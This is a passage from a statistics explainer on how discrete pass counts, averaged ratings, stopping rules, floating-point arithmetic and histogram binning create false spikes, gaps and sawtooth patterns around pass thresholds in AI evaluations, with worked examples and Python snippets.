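0.5     ###                                                        31
0.625   ###                                                        34
0.75    ####                                                       42
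0.875   #######                                                    68
1       ########################################################  564
```

The curve gives 14.9% at 0, 28.7% in between and 56.4% at 1. Its match with the observed shares is no evidence that it is right, because two adjustable parameters can nearly always fit two independent numbers. The real test is whether it predicts the share at each of the seven middle scores, and checking that would require the count at each score.

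The middle of this histogram is nearly flat, so a pile of items at 0.5 would stand out. At the top, the number of items jumps from 68 at 0.875 to 564 at 1. A pass mark of 0.9 would fall within that jump even though nobody had trained the model to reach that mark.

Other studies find the same shape. *SwS* (2025), which generates practice problems for a model's weak areas, reports that the two largest groups of problems were those a model always answered correctly and those it always answered incorrectly. This held for models from 3 to 32 billion parameters.

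Ordinary training can deepen the U. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracks each prompt's pass rate while a small model trains on school maths problems for 50 passes through the data. Two common methods, GRPO and RLOO, appear to push the pass rates towards 0 or 1, while the paper's own method keeps them spread out. A curve fitted to the suspicious scores may absorb some of the bunching the analyst wants to find. That is a reason to fit it to scores from an earlier version of the model instead, but the pass rates may have changed since then for reasons unrelated to any threshold.

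### Averaged ratings

Ratings have more than two possible values, so the binomial formula does not apply. If an item's ratings are independent, the analyst can compute the distribution of their sum by convolution, adding one rating at a time. Suppose that on a scale from 1 to 5, raters give a 1 in 5% of cases, a 2 in 10%, a 3 in 25%, a 4 in 40% and a 5 in 20%.

First take two ratings. They add up to 8 if they are 3 and 5, 5 and 3, or 4 and 4, so the chance is 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.16 = 26%. The same sum for every total gives 24% for a total of 7, 16% for 9 and 4% for 10. Then add the third rating. Three ratings reach 12 if a 5 follows a total of 7, a 4 follows 8, a 3 follows 9 or a 2 follows 10:

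```
0.20 × 0.24 + 0.40 × 0.26 + 0.25 × 0.16 + 0.10 × 0.04 = 0.196
```

So 19.6% of items average exactly 4. The rest of the distribution is:

| Sum | Average | Share of items |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 7 | 1 to 2.33 | 4.6% |
| 8 | 2.67 | 6.7% |
| 9 | 3 | 12.1% |
| 10 | 3.33 | 17.7% |
| 11 | 3.67 | 21.2% |
| 12 | 4 | 19.6% |
| 13 | 4.33 | 12.6% |
| 14 | 4.67 | 4.8% |
| 15 | 5 | 0.8% |

The shares rise and fall smoothly, with no spike at 4. This calculation assumes that all the items are equally good, so one rater's mark doesn't help predict another's. Real answers differ in quality, and raters tend to agree about the very good and very bad ones. At the other extreme, if all three raters always gave the same number, every average would be a whole number, with 40% of the items at exactly 4 and none at 3.67 or 4.33. The individual ratings have the same distribution in both cases.

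Real data fall between these two cases. If the raters are unanimous on half the items and independent on the other half, 29.8% of items average 4, compared with 10.6% at 3.67 and 6.3% at 4.33. This is a clear spike at a likely pass mark, and agreement between raters is enough to cause it. An analyst can predict the spike by grouping items of similar quality, convolving the ratings within each group and averaging the resulting distributions, as with pass rates.

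Raters who prefer certain numbers also change the prediction. Suppose three raters use a scale from 1 to 10 but give only even numbers. Every sum is then even, so the spacing between possible averages doubles from 1/3 to 2/3, and 13 of the 28 possible scores remain. If the raters give 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 as often as they gave 1 to 5 in the example, the table still applies with every average doubled, so 21.2% of items score 7.33, 19.6% score 8, and none score 7.67.

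The habit of giving even ratings doesn't have to be universal to affect the histogram. If 10% of ratings, scattered at random, are odd, the sum of three ratings is odd for only 24.4% of items, because one or all three of the ratings must be odd. The other 75.6% have even sums, so the histogram still alternates between tall and short bars.

### Items with different numbers of repeats

When n varies, the analyst works out the shares for each n and adds them up at each score. Suppose that n runs from 3 to 10, with an eighth of the items at each value, and that pass rates are uniform. An item with n repeats then has a 1/(n + 1) chance of each score it can get. Items with 4, 6, 8 or 10 repeats can all score 1/2, so its share is

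```
(1/5 + 1/7 + 1/9 + 1/11) / 8 = 6.8%
```

Only items with nine repeats can score 4/9, so its share is (1/10)/8, or 1.25%. The bar at 1/2 is more than five times as tall as its nearest neighbours at 4/9 and 5/9, although no pass rate is more common than any other. Here is the full prediction for all 33 attainable scores:

| Scores | Repeats that can give them | Share at each score |
|---|---|---|
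| 0 and 1 | all | 14.8% |
| 1/2 | 4, 6, 8, 10 | 6.8% |
| 1/3 and 2/3 | 3, 6, 9 | 6.2% |
| 1/4 and 3/4 | 4, 8 | 3.9% |
| 1/5, 2/5, 3/5 and 4/5 | 5, 10 | 3.2% |
| 1/6 and 5/6 | 6 | 1.8% |
| the six sevenths | 7 | 1.6% |
| 1/8, 3/8, 5/8 and 7/8 | 8 | 1.4% |
| 1/9, 2/9, 4/9, 5/9, 7/9 and 8/9 | 9 | 1.25% |
| 1/10, 3/10, 7/10 and 9/10 | 10 | 1.1% |

The tallest bars away from the ends are at 1/2, 1/3 and 2/3, and people tend to put thresholds at such round fractions. The pattern also holds when pass rates are spread differently. With a U-shaped beta distribution (α = β = 0.5), the shares at 1/2 and 4/9 fall to 4.7% and 0.84%, but the bar at 1/2 is still about five and a half times as tall as the one at 4/9.

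### Batting averages and seven mistakes at Los Alamos

Scientists who divide one count by another have met this problem for decades. Johnston, Schroder and Mallawaaratchy described it in a 1995 paper, *Statistical Artifacts in the Ratio of Discrete Quantities*, and again in later slides. Their example is the batting average in baseball, which is hits divided by times at bat, rounded to three decimals. An average of .333 is easy to get, with one hit in three attempts, two in six or three in nine. An average of .334 takes at least 287 attempts, with 96 hits. Many players don't bat that often in a whole season, so .334 is almost out of their reach, however well they hit.

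Johnston and colleagues also simulated the effect. They drew pairs of unrelated whole numbers between 0 and 255 from a bell-shaped distribution, divided one by the other and sorted the ratios into 256 bins between 0 and 5. The histogram had a jagged fine structure that neither set of numbers had. The jaggedness was worse with 1,024 bins, because narrower bins isolate more values that are nearly impossible to obtain. Using numbers up to 999 reduced it. Their example of how bad it can get was numbers from 0 to 9, which is about the size of pass counts from three to ten runs.

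In one of the simulations, several bins in a row were too high or too low. A run of high bars looks more like a real feature of the data than a single spike does.

They knew of seven cases at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where they worked, in which the artefact had fooled scientists, engineers or technicians:

| Work | What people took the artefact for |
|---|---|
| Data acquisition software | a software bug |
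| Electronics that convert signals to digital form | electronic noise |
| Dividing one image by another | video noise |
| Computer modelling | a calculation that had not converged |
| Light scattering | instrument problems |
| Fluorescence measurements of cells | a new subpopulation of cells |
| Looking for outliers | too many outliers |

Seven cases known to researchers at one laboratory are weak evidence of how common the mistake is, but they show that specialists make it and that people tend to look for an explanation in their own field. In an AI evaluation, that explanation could easily be that a model has learned to aim for the threshold. Among other things, the paper recommends modelling the artefact before interpreting the data.

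Biologists later found a version of this effect in much larger datasets. *Fractal-like Distributions over the Rational Numbers in High-throughput Biological and Clinical Data* (Trifonov, Pasqualucci and colleagues, 2010) describes distributions from gene sequencing and electronic health records that jump at fractions and are partly self-similar, meaning that parts of the pattern resemble the whole.

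### When repeats are not independent

All the pass/fail predictions above rely on attempts being independent once the item's pass rate is fixed. Kazdan and colleagues state this condition for their own method, requiring each attempt to be a fresh draw with the same chance of success. The condition fails when a model reflects on its last answer, repairs its code after an error message or adapts an attack to the previous refusal.

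Low temperature is a less obvious problem. Temperature controls how randomly a language model picks each next word. Near zero, the model nearly always picks the most likely word, so eight attempts at a task may be nearly identical. Suppose pass rates at normal temperature are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and at low temperature half of the tasks give eight identical results. Those eight results all pass or all fail, with the same probability of passing as a single attempt at normal temperature. The other half of the tasks behave as they do at normal temperature. Of 900 tasks, 275 would then score 0, 275 would score 1, and 50 would get each of the seven scores in between. The prediction from normal temperature was 100 tasks at every score.

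You could also say that an item with eight identical answers has a pass rate of 0 or 1 at that temperature. The binomial formula still works if the analyst measures pass rates at the evaluation's temperature, but it fails if the rates come from a different setting.

Partial copying can change the gaps between scores as well as the heights of the bars. Suppose a bug runs four attempts and records each result twice. The table lists eight results for every item, but the number of passes is always even, so only 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 can occur. If pass rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, 20% of items score exactly 0.5, compared with 11% for eight independent attempts, and none score 0.375. If the pass mark is 0.5, the histogram has a spike at the threshold and a gap just below it.

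The opposite can happen when the results in an average come from different questions. Tironi and colleagues apply the beta-binomial to prompt templates, scoring each template by its share of correct answers over a set of questions, and note that the formula ignores differences in difficulty between questions. In an extreme case, where the model always gets four questions right and four wrong, every template scores exactly 0.5. The binomial formula with p = 0.5 would put only 27% of them there.

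### When n depends on earlier results

The pooled calculation also assumes that the number of repeats is independent of the results. Many rating schemes violate this assumption to save money, for example by calling a third rater only when the first two disagree.

Suppose that the raters give pass or fail, and that the pass rates are uniform. A third of items get two passes, a third get two fails, and the remaining third go to a third rater. Those items end up at 1/3 or 2/3. An analyst who saw that two thirds of the items had two ratings and one third had three might pool the usual shares for n = 2 and n = 3, with this result:

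| Score | Pooled prediction | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.6% | 33.3% |
| 1/3 | 8.3% | 16.7% |
| 1/2 | 22.2% | 0% |
| 2/3 | 8.3% | 16.7% |
| 1 | 30.6% | 33.3% |

The pooled prediction puts more than a fifth of the items at 1/2. No item can have that score, because a third rater judges every item that gets one pass and one fail from the first two.

With ratings from 1 to 5, the same rule can create a spike. If independent raters follow the earlier rating distribution and a third rater is called only when the first two disagree, 28.8% of items average exactly 4, compared with 15.7% at 3.67 and 8.4% at 4.33. When every item had three ratings, 4 was slightly less common than 3.67. The extra items at 4 are mainly those where the first two raters both gave a 4, so there was no third rating.

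Repeated runs can have stopping rules too. Kazdan and colleagues mention a method that stops sampling once a clear majority has emerged. A simpler rule is to retry a task until it passes, with a limit of eight attempts. The score can only be 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/8, or 0 if every attempt fails. If pass rates are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, half of the items score 1 and a sixth score 1/2, and none can score between those two values.

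Kazdan and colleagues use an adaptive rule that gives the next attempt to the problem with the fewest successes so far, breaking ties in favour of the one with the fewest attempts. They show that the beta-binomial fit remains valid, because the rule depends only on past results and so adds nothing to the formula that depends on α or β. The fit can therefore still be used to estimate the spread of pass rates. But the histogram of scores depends on the stopping rule, so the analyst can't predict it by pooling items as if each n had been fixed in advance.

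Missing results can link n to the outcome. If a model's unreadable answers come mostly from hard questions and the analyst drops those answers, the items with fewer usable attempts will have lower pass rates, so the calculation needs a separate distribution of pass rates for them. Selecting ratings can also make the prediction wrong. In HelpSteer3-Preference, the team kept the three ratings that agreed most, so the convolution would predict too few unanimous items because it treats the three as a random choice.

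For most of these schemes, simulation is easier than a formula. The program needs to follow the rule that the evaluation actually used. This one handles the third pass/fail rater:

```
from random import random
from collections import Counter

counts = Counter()
for _ in range(100_000):
    p = random()                        # uniform pass rates
    results = [random() < p, random() < p]
    if results[0] != results[1]:
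        results.append(random() < p)    # third rater
    counts[sum(results) / len(results)] += 1
```

It puts about 33,000 items at each of 0 and 1, and about 17,000 at each of 1/3 and 2/3. Replacing the line that sets p with `p = betavariate(0.28, 0.11)` gives a U-shaped spread. The `betavariate` function is in the same `random` module.

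## Checking where the threshold falls among the attainable scores

The share of items that pass depends on which attainable scores lie above the threshold and whether one lies exactly on it. An analyst can check this in three steps:

1. Multiply the threshold by the number of repeats, which gives tn.
2. Round tn up to a whole number. This is the required count, the smallest number of passes that meets the threshold.
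3. If tn was already a whole number, an attainable score lies exactly on the threshold. An item with that score passes if the rule is "at least t" and fails if the rule is "more than t", which takes one more pass.

With a threshold of 0.8 and eight runs, tn (the threshold times the number of runs) is 6.4, so an item needs at least seven passes, which is a score of 0.875. With five runs, tn is exactly 4, so an item with four passes qualifies if the rule is "at least 0.8" but not if it is "above 0.8".

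For averaged ratings, the same steps give the total that the ratings must reach. Three ratings with a threshold of 3.5 need a total of 10.5, which rounds up to 11, so the lowest passing average is 3.67. On a weighted rubric, rounding up may give a total that no set of criteria can produce, in which case the analyst has to use the next attainable total. The earlier rubric with weights of 3, 3 and 2 has a maximum of 8, so a threshold of 0.5 needs 4 points. No combination of weights adds up to 4, so the lowest passing total is 5.

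Rounding the threshold can also change the required count. Suppose a team wants two passes out of three and writes the threshold as 0.67. Because 0.67 is slightly more than two thirds, tn is 2.01 and the required count is 3. Writing 0.66 or 2/3 would have given the intended rule.

### "At least" and "more than"

With five runs and a threshold of 0.8, "at least" accepts four or five passes and "more than" accepts only five. The binomial formula gives these chances of passing:

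| Items | At least 0.8 | More than 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| p = 0.5 | 18.8% | 3.1% |
| p = 0.8 | 73.7% | 32.8% |
| p = 0.9 | 91.9% | 59.0% |
| Pass rates spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 33.3% | 16.7% |

On the benchmark in the last row, changing the rule from "at least 0.8" to "more than 0.8" halves the number of solved tasks. The two rules differ only on items that score exactly 0.8, so the difference is largest when the histogram has a spike at the threshold. With eight runs, no item can score exactly 0.8, so both rules give the same result.

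### The sawtooth

One stated threshold can be strict or lenient depending on n. Take an item whose underlying pass rate is 0.8, and a rule that it must score at least 0.8. Its chance of passing is 0.41 with four runs, 0.74 with five, 0.50 with eight and 0.68 with ten:

```
runs  needed  chance of passing
 4      4     ####################                   41%
 5      4     #####################################  74%
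 6      5     #################################      66%
 7      6     #############################          58%
 8      7     #########################              50%
 9      8     ######################                 44%
10      8     ##################################     68%
11      9     ###############################        62%
12     10     ############################           56%
13     11     #########################              50%
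14     12     ######################                 45%
15     12     ################################       65%
```

This pattern, called a sawtooth, arises from the number of failures the rule allows. With four runs, it allows none. From five to nine runs it allows one, and each extra run is another opportunity for a second failure, so the chance of passing keeps falling. At ten runs the rule allows two failures, and the chance of passing jumps.

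The jumps in an item's chance of passing shrink slowly as the number of runs grows. The same item still passes 48% of the time with 99 runs and 56% with 100.

If a developer changes n between two evaluations, the results can look as if the model had changed. Suppose every task in a benchmark has a pass rate of 0.8, and the developer runs each one eight times. About 50% of the tasks reach the threshold. For the next version of the model, the developer cuts the runs to five to save money. That version is slightly worse, with a pass rate of 0.75 on every task, but about 63% of the tasks now reach the threshold, a gain of 13 points.

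Real benchmarks have a mixture of tasks, and many of them are far from the threshold, which makes the effect smaller. This table uses the uniform spread and the U-shaped curve that matched the hospital data in the previous section:

| Runs | Lowest passing score | Tasks that pass, uniform | Tasks that pass, U-shaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 20.0% | 61.0% |
| 5 | 0.8 | 33.3% | 67.1% |
| 8 | 0.875 | 22.2% | 63.2% |
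| 10 | 0.8 | 27.3% | 65.5% |

Even on the U-shaped benchmark, going from four runs to five adds six points, enough to be mistaken for progress. A fair comparison uses the same number of runs for both models. If one model has ten runs per task and the other has eight, the analyst can recompute the first model's scores from its first eight runs.

Sometimes n varies between items unintentionally, as when *MindLoom* drops unreadable answers from its three attempts per question. With a threshold of 0.5, a question with one right and two wrong answers would score 1/3 and fail. If one of the wrong answers were unreadable, the question would score 1/2 and pass.

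### The same oscillation in confidence intervals

An analyst may put a confidence interval around each pass rate to allow for luck. A 95% interval should contain the underlying pass rate in 95% of repeated evaluations. The share of evaluations in which it actually does is called its coverage, which also follows a sawtooth pattern.

*Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) examines the standard textbook interval, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 × √(rate × (1 − rate)/n). When the underlying rate is 0.5, the interval's coverage is 95.1% with 17 results but only 90.4% with 18. Coverage drops because the interval for five passes no longer includes 0.5. Five passes in 17 runs give 0.294 ± 0.217, which just reaches 0.5, while five in 18 give 0.278 ± 0.207, which only reaches 0.485. The interval therefore contains 0.5 for 5 to 12 passes when n is 17, but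 only for 6 to 12 when n is 18.

More runs don't guarantee better coverage, which is still only 91.9% at n = 40. Brown and colleagues attribute the oscillation to the lattice structure of the binomial distribution and say no method can avoid it entirely without adding randomness. For 40 or fewer results, they recommend the Wilson or Jeffreys interval instead, both of which most statistics packages can compute.

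*Binomial probabilities at a fixed distance from the mode* (2026) relates the oscillation of these probabilities to the fraction left over when a cut-off is rounded up to a whole count. The same kind of fraction causes the sawtooth in pass rates. For a threshold of 0.8, the required count equals 0.8 times the number of runs at five runs, exceeds it by 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 at six, seven, eight and nine runs, and equals it again at ten. The chance of passing falls as this excess grows.

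The 2026 paper also points out that Brown and colleagues reduce the oscillation by averaging over many underlying rates. Varied tasks in a benchmark have a similar effect. Going from 99 runs to 100 adds 8 percentage points to the chance that a task with p = 0.8 passes, but only 0.8 points to the share of tasks that pass when pass rates are uniformly distributed.

Statistical tests that compare a count with a cut-off have the same problem. In its manual, the statistical software company SAS uses the word "sawtooth" to describe the power of an exact binomial test, which is the test's chance of detecting a real effect. In its example, an airline wants to know how many flights to observe to show that a new schedule has reduced late arrivals from 30%. Observing a few more flights can lower the power, sometimes substantially. This happens because the cut-off has to be a whole number of late flights,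 so the test's real false-positive rate falls below the target by an amount that changes with the sample size.

### Errors from computer arithmetic

The check can go wrong because computers store most decimals only approximately. In standard floating-point arithmetic, 0.55 × 100 comes out as 55.00000000000001. Rounding up gives 56, so an item with 55 passes out of 100 fails a 0.55 threshold that it meets exactly.

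An error can also make the product too small, as when 0.29 × 100 comes out as 28.999999999999996. Rounding up still gives the correct 29 for "at least", but a program that finds the count for "more than" by rounding down and adding 1 will get 29 instead of 30.

Rounding error can push a score below the threshold even when there are few runs. If a program calculates the pass rate as 1 minus the failure rate, an item with four failures in five runs scores 1 − 0.8, which the computer gives as 0.19999999999999996, so the item fails a threshold of 0.2. Dividing passes by runs is safer, since 1/5 and 0.2 are stored as the same number. But machine-learning software often saves scores in a shorter, 32-bit format. In that format 7/10 becomes roughly 0.69999999, which fails if a later program compares it with a 64-bit 0.7.

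These errors are so small that they matter only when an item scores exactly on the threshold, so they are easy to miss in testing. But if many items share that score, one error can move the whole spike across the threshold.

The remedy is to compare whole-number counts and to write the threshold as an exact fraction:

```
from fractions import Fraction
from math import ceil, floor

t = Fraction("0.55")                      # exactly 11/20
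n = 100
at_least = ceil(t * n)                    # 55 passes
more_than = floor(t * n) + 1              # 56 passes
on_threshold = (t * n).denominator == 1   # True
```

Without the quotation marks around 0.55, Python converts the slightly inaccurate stored number into a fraction, and the required count is 56 again.

### Thresholds for choosing training problems

Developers who filter problems for reinforcement learning word their thresholds in many ways. A few state a count, which needs no rounding and makes the end points clear. For example, *Sage-Med* (2026), about a medical model that handles images and text, prioritizes questions with two to six correct answers out of eight.

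Limits stated as rates are less clear. *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives 0.2 and 0.8 as an example of symmetrical limits. With eight attempts, these limits select two to six passes, as in *Sage-Med*, whether or not the limits are included. With five attempts, both limits are attainable. If pass rates are uniform, including the limits keeps two thirds of the problems (those with one to four passes), and excluding them keeps one third (those with two or three).

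*S1-VL* (2026), which describes a model for scientific reasoning with images, keeps problems with a pass rate below 0.4 in ten attempts. Four passes give a score of exactly 0.4, so the rule allows at most three. Someone reproducing the work who read the rule as "0.4 or below" would also keep every problem with four passes. If pass rates were uniformly distributed, this would raise the share of problems kept from 36% to 45%.

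*Klear-Reasoner* (2025) generates 16 answers to each coding problem and keeps the problem if its "pass@16" is greater than 0.5. Here pass@16 probably means the share of correct answers. In that case, eight passes land exactly on the threshold, and a problem needs nine to be kept. The term usually means the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds, which would make a single success enough. But a cut-off of 0.5 would be an odd way to ask for one success, and the paper's rule for maths problems requires a majority of the 16 answers to be correct.

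*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) discards problems as too easy when a weak model's pass rate over 16 runs is at least 15/16. Rounding that limit to 0.94 would have discarded only problems with 16 passes, because 0.94 × 16 is 15.04. For science problems, a stronger model's pass rate must also exceed the weak model's by at least 0.5. Both rates are multiples of 1/16, so the stronger model needs at least eight more passes.

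Some filters only require a mixture of successes and failures. *Act Wisely* (2026), on teaching models when to use tools, drops problems that are solved in all eight attempts or in none. Scores of 0 and 1 are attainable for every n, but this rule is stricter when n is smaller. A problem with a pass rate of 0.9 has a 57% chance of being kept with eight attempts and an 81% chance with 16.

| Source | Rule | n | tn | Passes that keep a problem | Threshold attainable? |
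|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Sage-Med* | 2 to 6 correct | 8 | 2 and 6 | 2 to 6 | yes |
| *S²R* | 0.1 to 0.7 | 8 | 0.8 and 5.6 | 1 to 5 | no |
| *S1-VL* | below 0.4 | 10 | 4 | 0 to 3 | yes |
| *Klear-Reasoner* | more than 0.5 | 16 | 8 | 9 to 16 | yes |

### Thresholds on a judge's ratings

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source tool that creates test scenarios for a behaviour such as sabotage, then asks a judge model to rate each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears. The headline result is the share of transcripts that score at least 7. Elsewhere, the paper describes this as the share whose score "exceeds a certain threshold", which would normally mean 8 or more. But a score of 7 does count, because the paper explicitly writes "≥7" and groups scores of 7 to 10 as high.

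With one rating per transcript, n is 1 and 7 is attainable, so "at least 7" and "more than 7" are a full point apart. The tool can also collect several independent ratings. If an analyst averaged five of them, the total would have to reach 35 for "at least 7" and 36 for "more than 7", which is an average of 7.2. In practice the gap might stay close to a full point. Gupta and colleagues had judges rate 50 transcripts five times each and found that Claude Sonnet 4 almost never changed its rating, so nearly all its averages would still be whole numbers. GPT-5 varied much more, so its averages would take more of the values between whole numbers.

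Averaging would also create scores that the tool's groups don't cover. The medium group runs from 4 to 6 and the high group from 7 to 10, so an average of 6.4 belongs to neither.

### Capability thresholds in system cards

AI developers often release a model with a system card, a report on its abilities and safety tests. They use thresholds on some of these tests to help decide which safeguards the model needs. These thresholds usually apply to the model's overall result rather than to each task, but the same check works.

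Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) uses 42 difficult software problems with ten runs each. The threshold is an average pass rate "greater than 50%". A model can score exactly 50%, with 210 passes out of 420, so it needs 211 to exceed the threshold. Opus 4 averaged 16.6 problems, or 166 passes. In Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026), the set had grown to 45 problems, which raised the required count to 226 out of 450. Sonnet 4.6 averaged 21.7 problems, or 217 passes, nine short of the required count.

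With this many results, "at least" and "more than" differ by a single pass. In a single run on the old set, they would differ by a whole problem: "at least" would require 21 and "more than" would require 22. On the new set, both would require 23, because half of 45 is not a whole number. The Sonnet 4.6 card words other thresholds differently. For example, a model reaches the threshold on a multiple-choice virology test if it "meets, or exceeds" the experts' average of 22.1%.

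The 2025 card also has an example of one threshold with two values of n. In a task from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, the model writes a program to find near-duplicate lines in a file. Its program succeeds if it reaches 80% on F1, a measure that combines how many duplicates it finds with how often its finds are correct. The threshold is success in 20% of trials:

| Model | Trials | 20% of trials | Required count | Threshold attainable? | Successes |
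|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 46 | 9.2 | 10 | no | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 29 | 5.8 | 6 | no | 8 |

A model with a long-run success rate of exactly 20% would have a 44% chance of reaching the threshold in 46 trials and a 54% chance in 29. The threshold was therefore slightly easier for Sonnet 4 to reach, though both models exceeded it by some margin.

Anthropic applied another rule to a survey of its own staff. It could rule out a certain level of ability only if fewer than half of the participants believed that the model could completely automate a junior researcher's job. (The rule also limited how much the model could boost their productivity.) Four people took part for Opus 4, so the rule allowed at most one yes, or 25%. For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic surveyed 18 people, so the rule allowed up to eight, or 44%. Nobody said yes in either survey.

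## Choosing histogram bins

Correct scores can still produce a false gap or spike at the threshold if the histogram's bins don't line up with the attainable scores. When every item has the same number of repeats, the safest choice is one bar for each attainable score. If that makes too many bars, an analyst can group neighbouring scores, as long as every bar covers the same number of scores. Either way, the edges should lie midway between attainable scores, with one edge just below the required count so that no bar mixes items that pass with items that fail.

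The simplest way to follow this rule is to plot the number of passes instead of the score. For eight runs per task, this code puts edges at −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and so on up to 8.5:

```
import numpy as np

n = 8
edges = np.arange(n + 2) - 0.5
tasks, _ = np.histogram(passes, bins=edges)   # passes = whole numbers, 0 to 8
```

With a threshold of 0.5 the required count is 4, and the edge at 3.5 separates the tasks that pass from those that fail.

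Placing bin edges midway between possible scores also protects against rounding error. NumPy, the Python library used here, makes ten equal bins by default. With ten runs per task and scores from 0 to 1, every possible score except 0 and 1 lies on the edge between two bins. The computer stores some of these edges slightly too high, so scores of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.7 each fall into the bin below. The bin starting at 0.5 then holds two possible scores, 0.5 and 0.6, while the bins starting at 0.3 and 0.7 hold none.

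### Three histograms redrawn

A bin of width w covers w × n spacings. Unless that is a whole number, some bins hold one more attainable score than others. With bins 0.1 wide and eight runs, it is 0.8, so a bin holds either one score or none. This is what went wrong in the opening example of 900 tasks, where the bin from 0.4 to 0.5 was empty. With midway edges, the bars near the pass mark are level:

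| Bar | Passes | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1875 to 0.3125 | 2 | 100 |
| 0.3125 to 0.4375 | 3 | 100 |
| 0.4375 to 0.5625 | 4 | 100 |
| 0.5625 to 0.6875 | 5 | 100 |

The other five bars also hold 100 tasks each.

More runs can replace the gap with a spike. With twelve runs, a bin 0.1 wide covers 1.2 spacings and holds one score or two. The bin starting at 0.5 holds both 0.5 and 0.583, while the one before it holds only 0.417. If 1,300 tasks are spread evenly over the 13 attainable scores, the bar at the pass mark has 200 tasks and the bar below it has 100. The bars at the two ends also have 200, but an analyst who is looking for bunching will notice the one at 0.5. Grouping the scores in pairs removes the spike:

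| Passes | Scores | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0, 0.083 | 200 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.167, 0.25 | 200 |
| 4 and 5 | 0.333, 0.417 | 200 |
| 6 and 7 | 0.5, 0.583 | 200 |
| 8 and 9 | 0.667, 0.75 | 200 |
| 10 and 11 | 0.833, 0.917 | 200 |
| 12 | 1 | 100 |

Thirteen possible scores don't divide evenly into pairs, so one bar has to hold a single score. That bar should be at an end, away from the threshold, with a label explaining why it is short. A score of 1 is a good choice for it because so many AI tasks receive that score.

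Ratings have the same problem. Three raters on a 1-to-5 scale produce averages a third of a point apart, and bins a quarter of a point wide look natural on such a scale. The distribution of ratings from the section on prediction, applied to 1,000 independent items, gives this histogram from 3 upwards:

```
average        items
3.00 to 3.25   ############            121
3.25 to 3.50   ##################      177
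3.50 to 3.75   #####################   212
3.75 to 4.00                             0
4.00 to 4.25   ####################    196   <- pass mark at 4.0
4.25 to 4.50   #############           126
4.50 to 4.75   #####                    48
4.75 to 5.00   #                         8
```

The bin just below 4 is empty, and so are the bins just below 2 and 3. The bin below 5 escapes only because the last bin usually includes its upper edge, so it holds the items that average exactly 5. With bars a third of a point wide, the gap disappears:

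| Bar | Average | Items |
|---|---|---|
| 3.17 to 3.50 | 3.33 | 177 |
| 3.50 to 3.83 | 3.67 | 212 |
| 3.83 to 4.17 | 4 | 196 |
| 4.17 to 4.50 | 4.33 | 126 |

### Why narrower bins make it worse

When the possible scores are evenly spaced, using narrower bins to examine an odd gap only adds empty bins. The nine possible scores from eight pass/fail runs fill nine bins out of 20, and still only nine out of 100. If the threshold is an attainable score and a bin edge lies on it, any bin width smaller than the spacing between scores leaves an empty bin just below the threshold.

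*Identifying Excessively Rounded or Truncated Data* (Knuth, Castle and Wheeler, 2016) describes the same effect in measurements. Once the bins are narrower than the precision of the data, adding more bins doesn't change how many are occupied or how many data points each occupied bin holds. Knuth and colleagues drew 1,000 values from a bell curve, rounded them to one decimal and plotted them in many bins. The plot looked like a picket fence, and the bell shape was hard to see. Johnston and colleagues had also found that their ratios became more jagged with finer bins.

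### Automatic bin rules

Plotting software can choose the number of bins from the data. The common rules assume a score that can take any value, so they may give too many bins or, with luck, the right number. Two of them set the bin width as follows, where N is the number of items:

```
Freedman-Diaconis:  2 × (interquartile range) / N^(1/3)
Scott:              3.49 × (standard deviation) / N^(1/3)
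```

The interquartile range is the distance between the scores a quarter and three quarters of the way up the sorted list. For the 900 tasks it is 0.5, which gives a Freedman-Diaconis width of 0.104. The software rounds the number of bins up to ten, which brings back the false gap below 0.5. Scott's rule gives a width of 0.117 and therefore nine bins, which by luck hold one score value each. With 1,125 tasks in the same proportions, Scott's rule also gives ten bins.

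For plots, NumPy suggests its "auto" option, which uses the narrower of the Freedman-Diaconis width and the width from a third rule, Sturges. On the 900 tasks, it makes eleven bins. Two are empty, from about 0.27 to 0.36 and from about 0.64 to 0.73, so there would be a gap just below a threshold of 0.75.

These rules suit a lattice less well as the dataset grows, because the number of bins grows with the cube root of the number of items while the number of attainable scores stays the same. For 9,000 tasks with nine attainable scores, Freedman-Diaconis gives 21 bins, so 12 are empty. The rule also fails when the interquartile range is zero, because the recommended bin width is then zero too. This happens in the contract dataset described earlier, where more than three quarters of items (75.8%) passed all eight runs and so scored exactly 1.

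Plotting counts of passes helps somewhat. Since version 2.1.0, NumPy has kept automatic bins at least 1 wide for whole-number data, because narrower ones produce "spurious empty bins". This applies only to data stored as whole numbers, so it doesn't help with pass rates such as 0.375. The rule can also leave the last bin too full. In the documentation's example, the values from 0 to 5 get only five bins, so 4 and 5 share the last one. For the 900 tasks, it would put seven and eight passes together in a bar of 200 tasks. Setting the bin edges by hand avoids this.

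Knuth (2013), in *Optimal Data-Based Binning for Histograms*, treats the histogram as a model of the data and chooses the number of bins that is most probable given the data. For ordinary measurements, this probability rises quickly to a peak as bins are added, then falls because the extra bins begin to fit random noise. For rounded data, it may have no useful peak, because narrower bins can keep improving the fit by concentrating all the model's probability in thin bars at the few values that occur.

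The effect on the 900 tasks is large. These are the logarithms of the relative probabilities from Knuth's formula, with one bin as the baseline:

| Bins | Log of relative probability | Empty bins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | −23 | 0 |
| 100 | 1,976 | 91 |
| 1,000 | 3,331 | 991 |

The value keeps rising towards 3,872, so the rule would keep adding bins until it reached the software's limit. One bin does better than nine because the scores are spread evenly, and a single bar is enough to describe an even spread.

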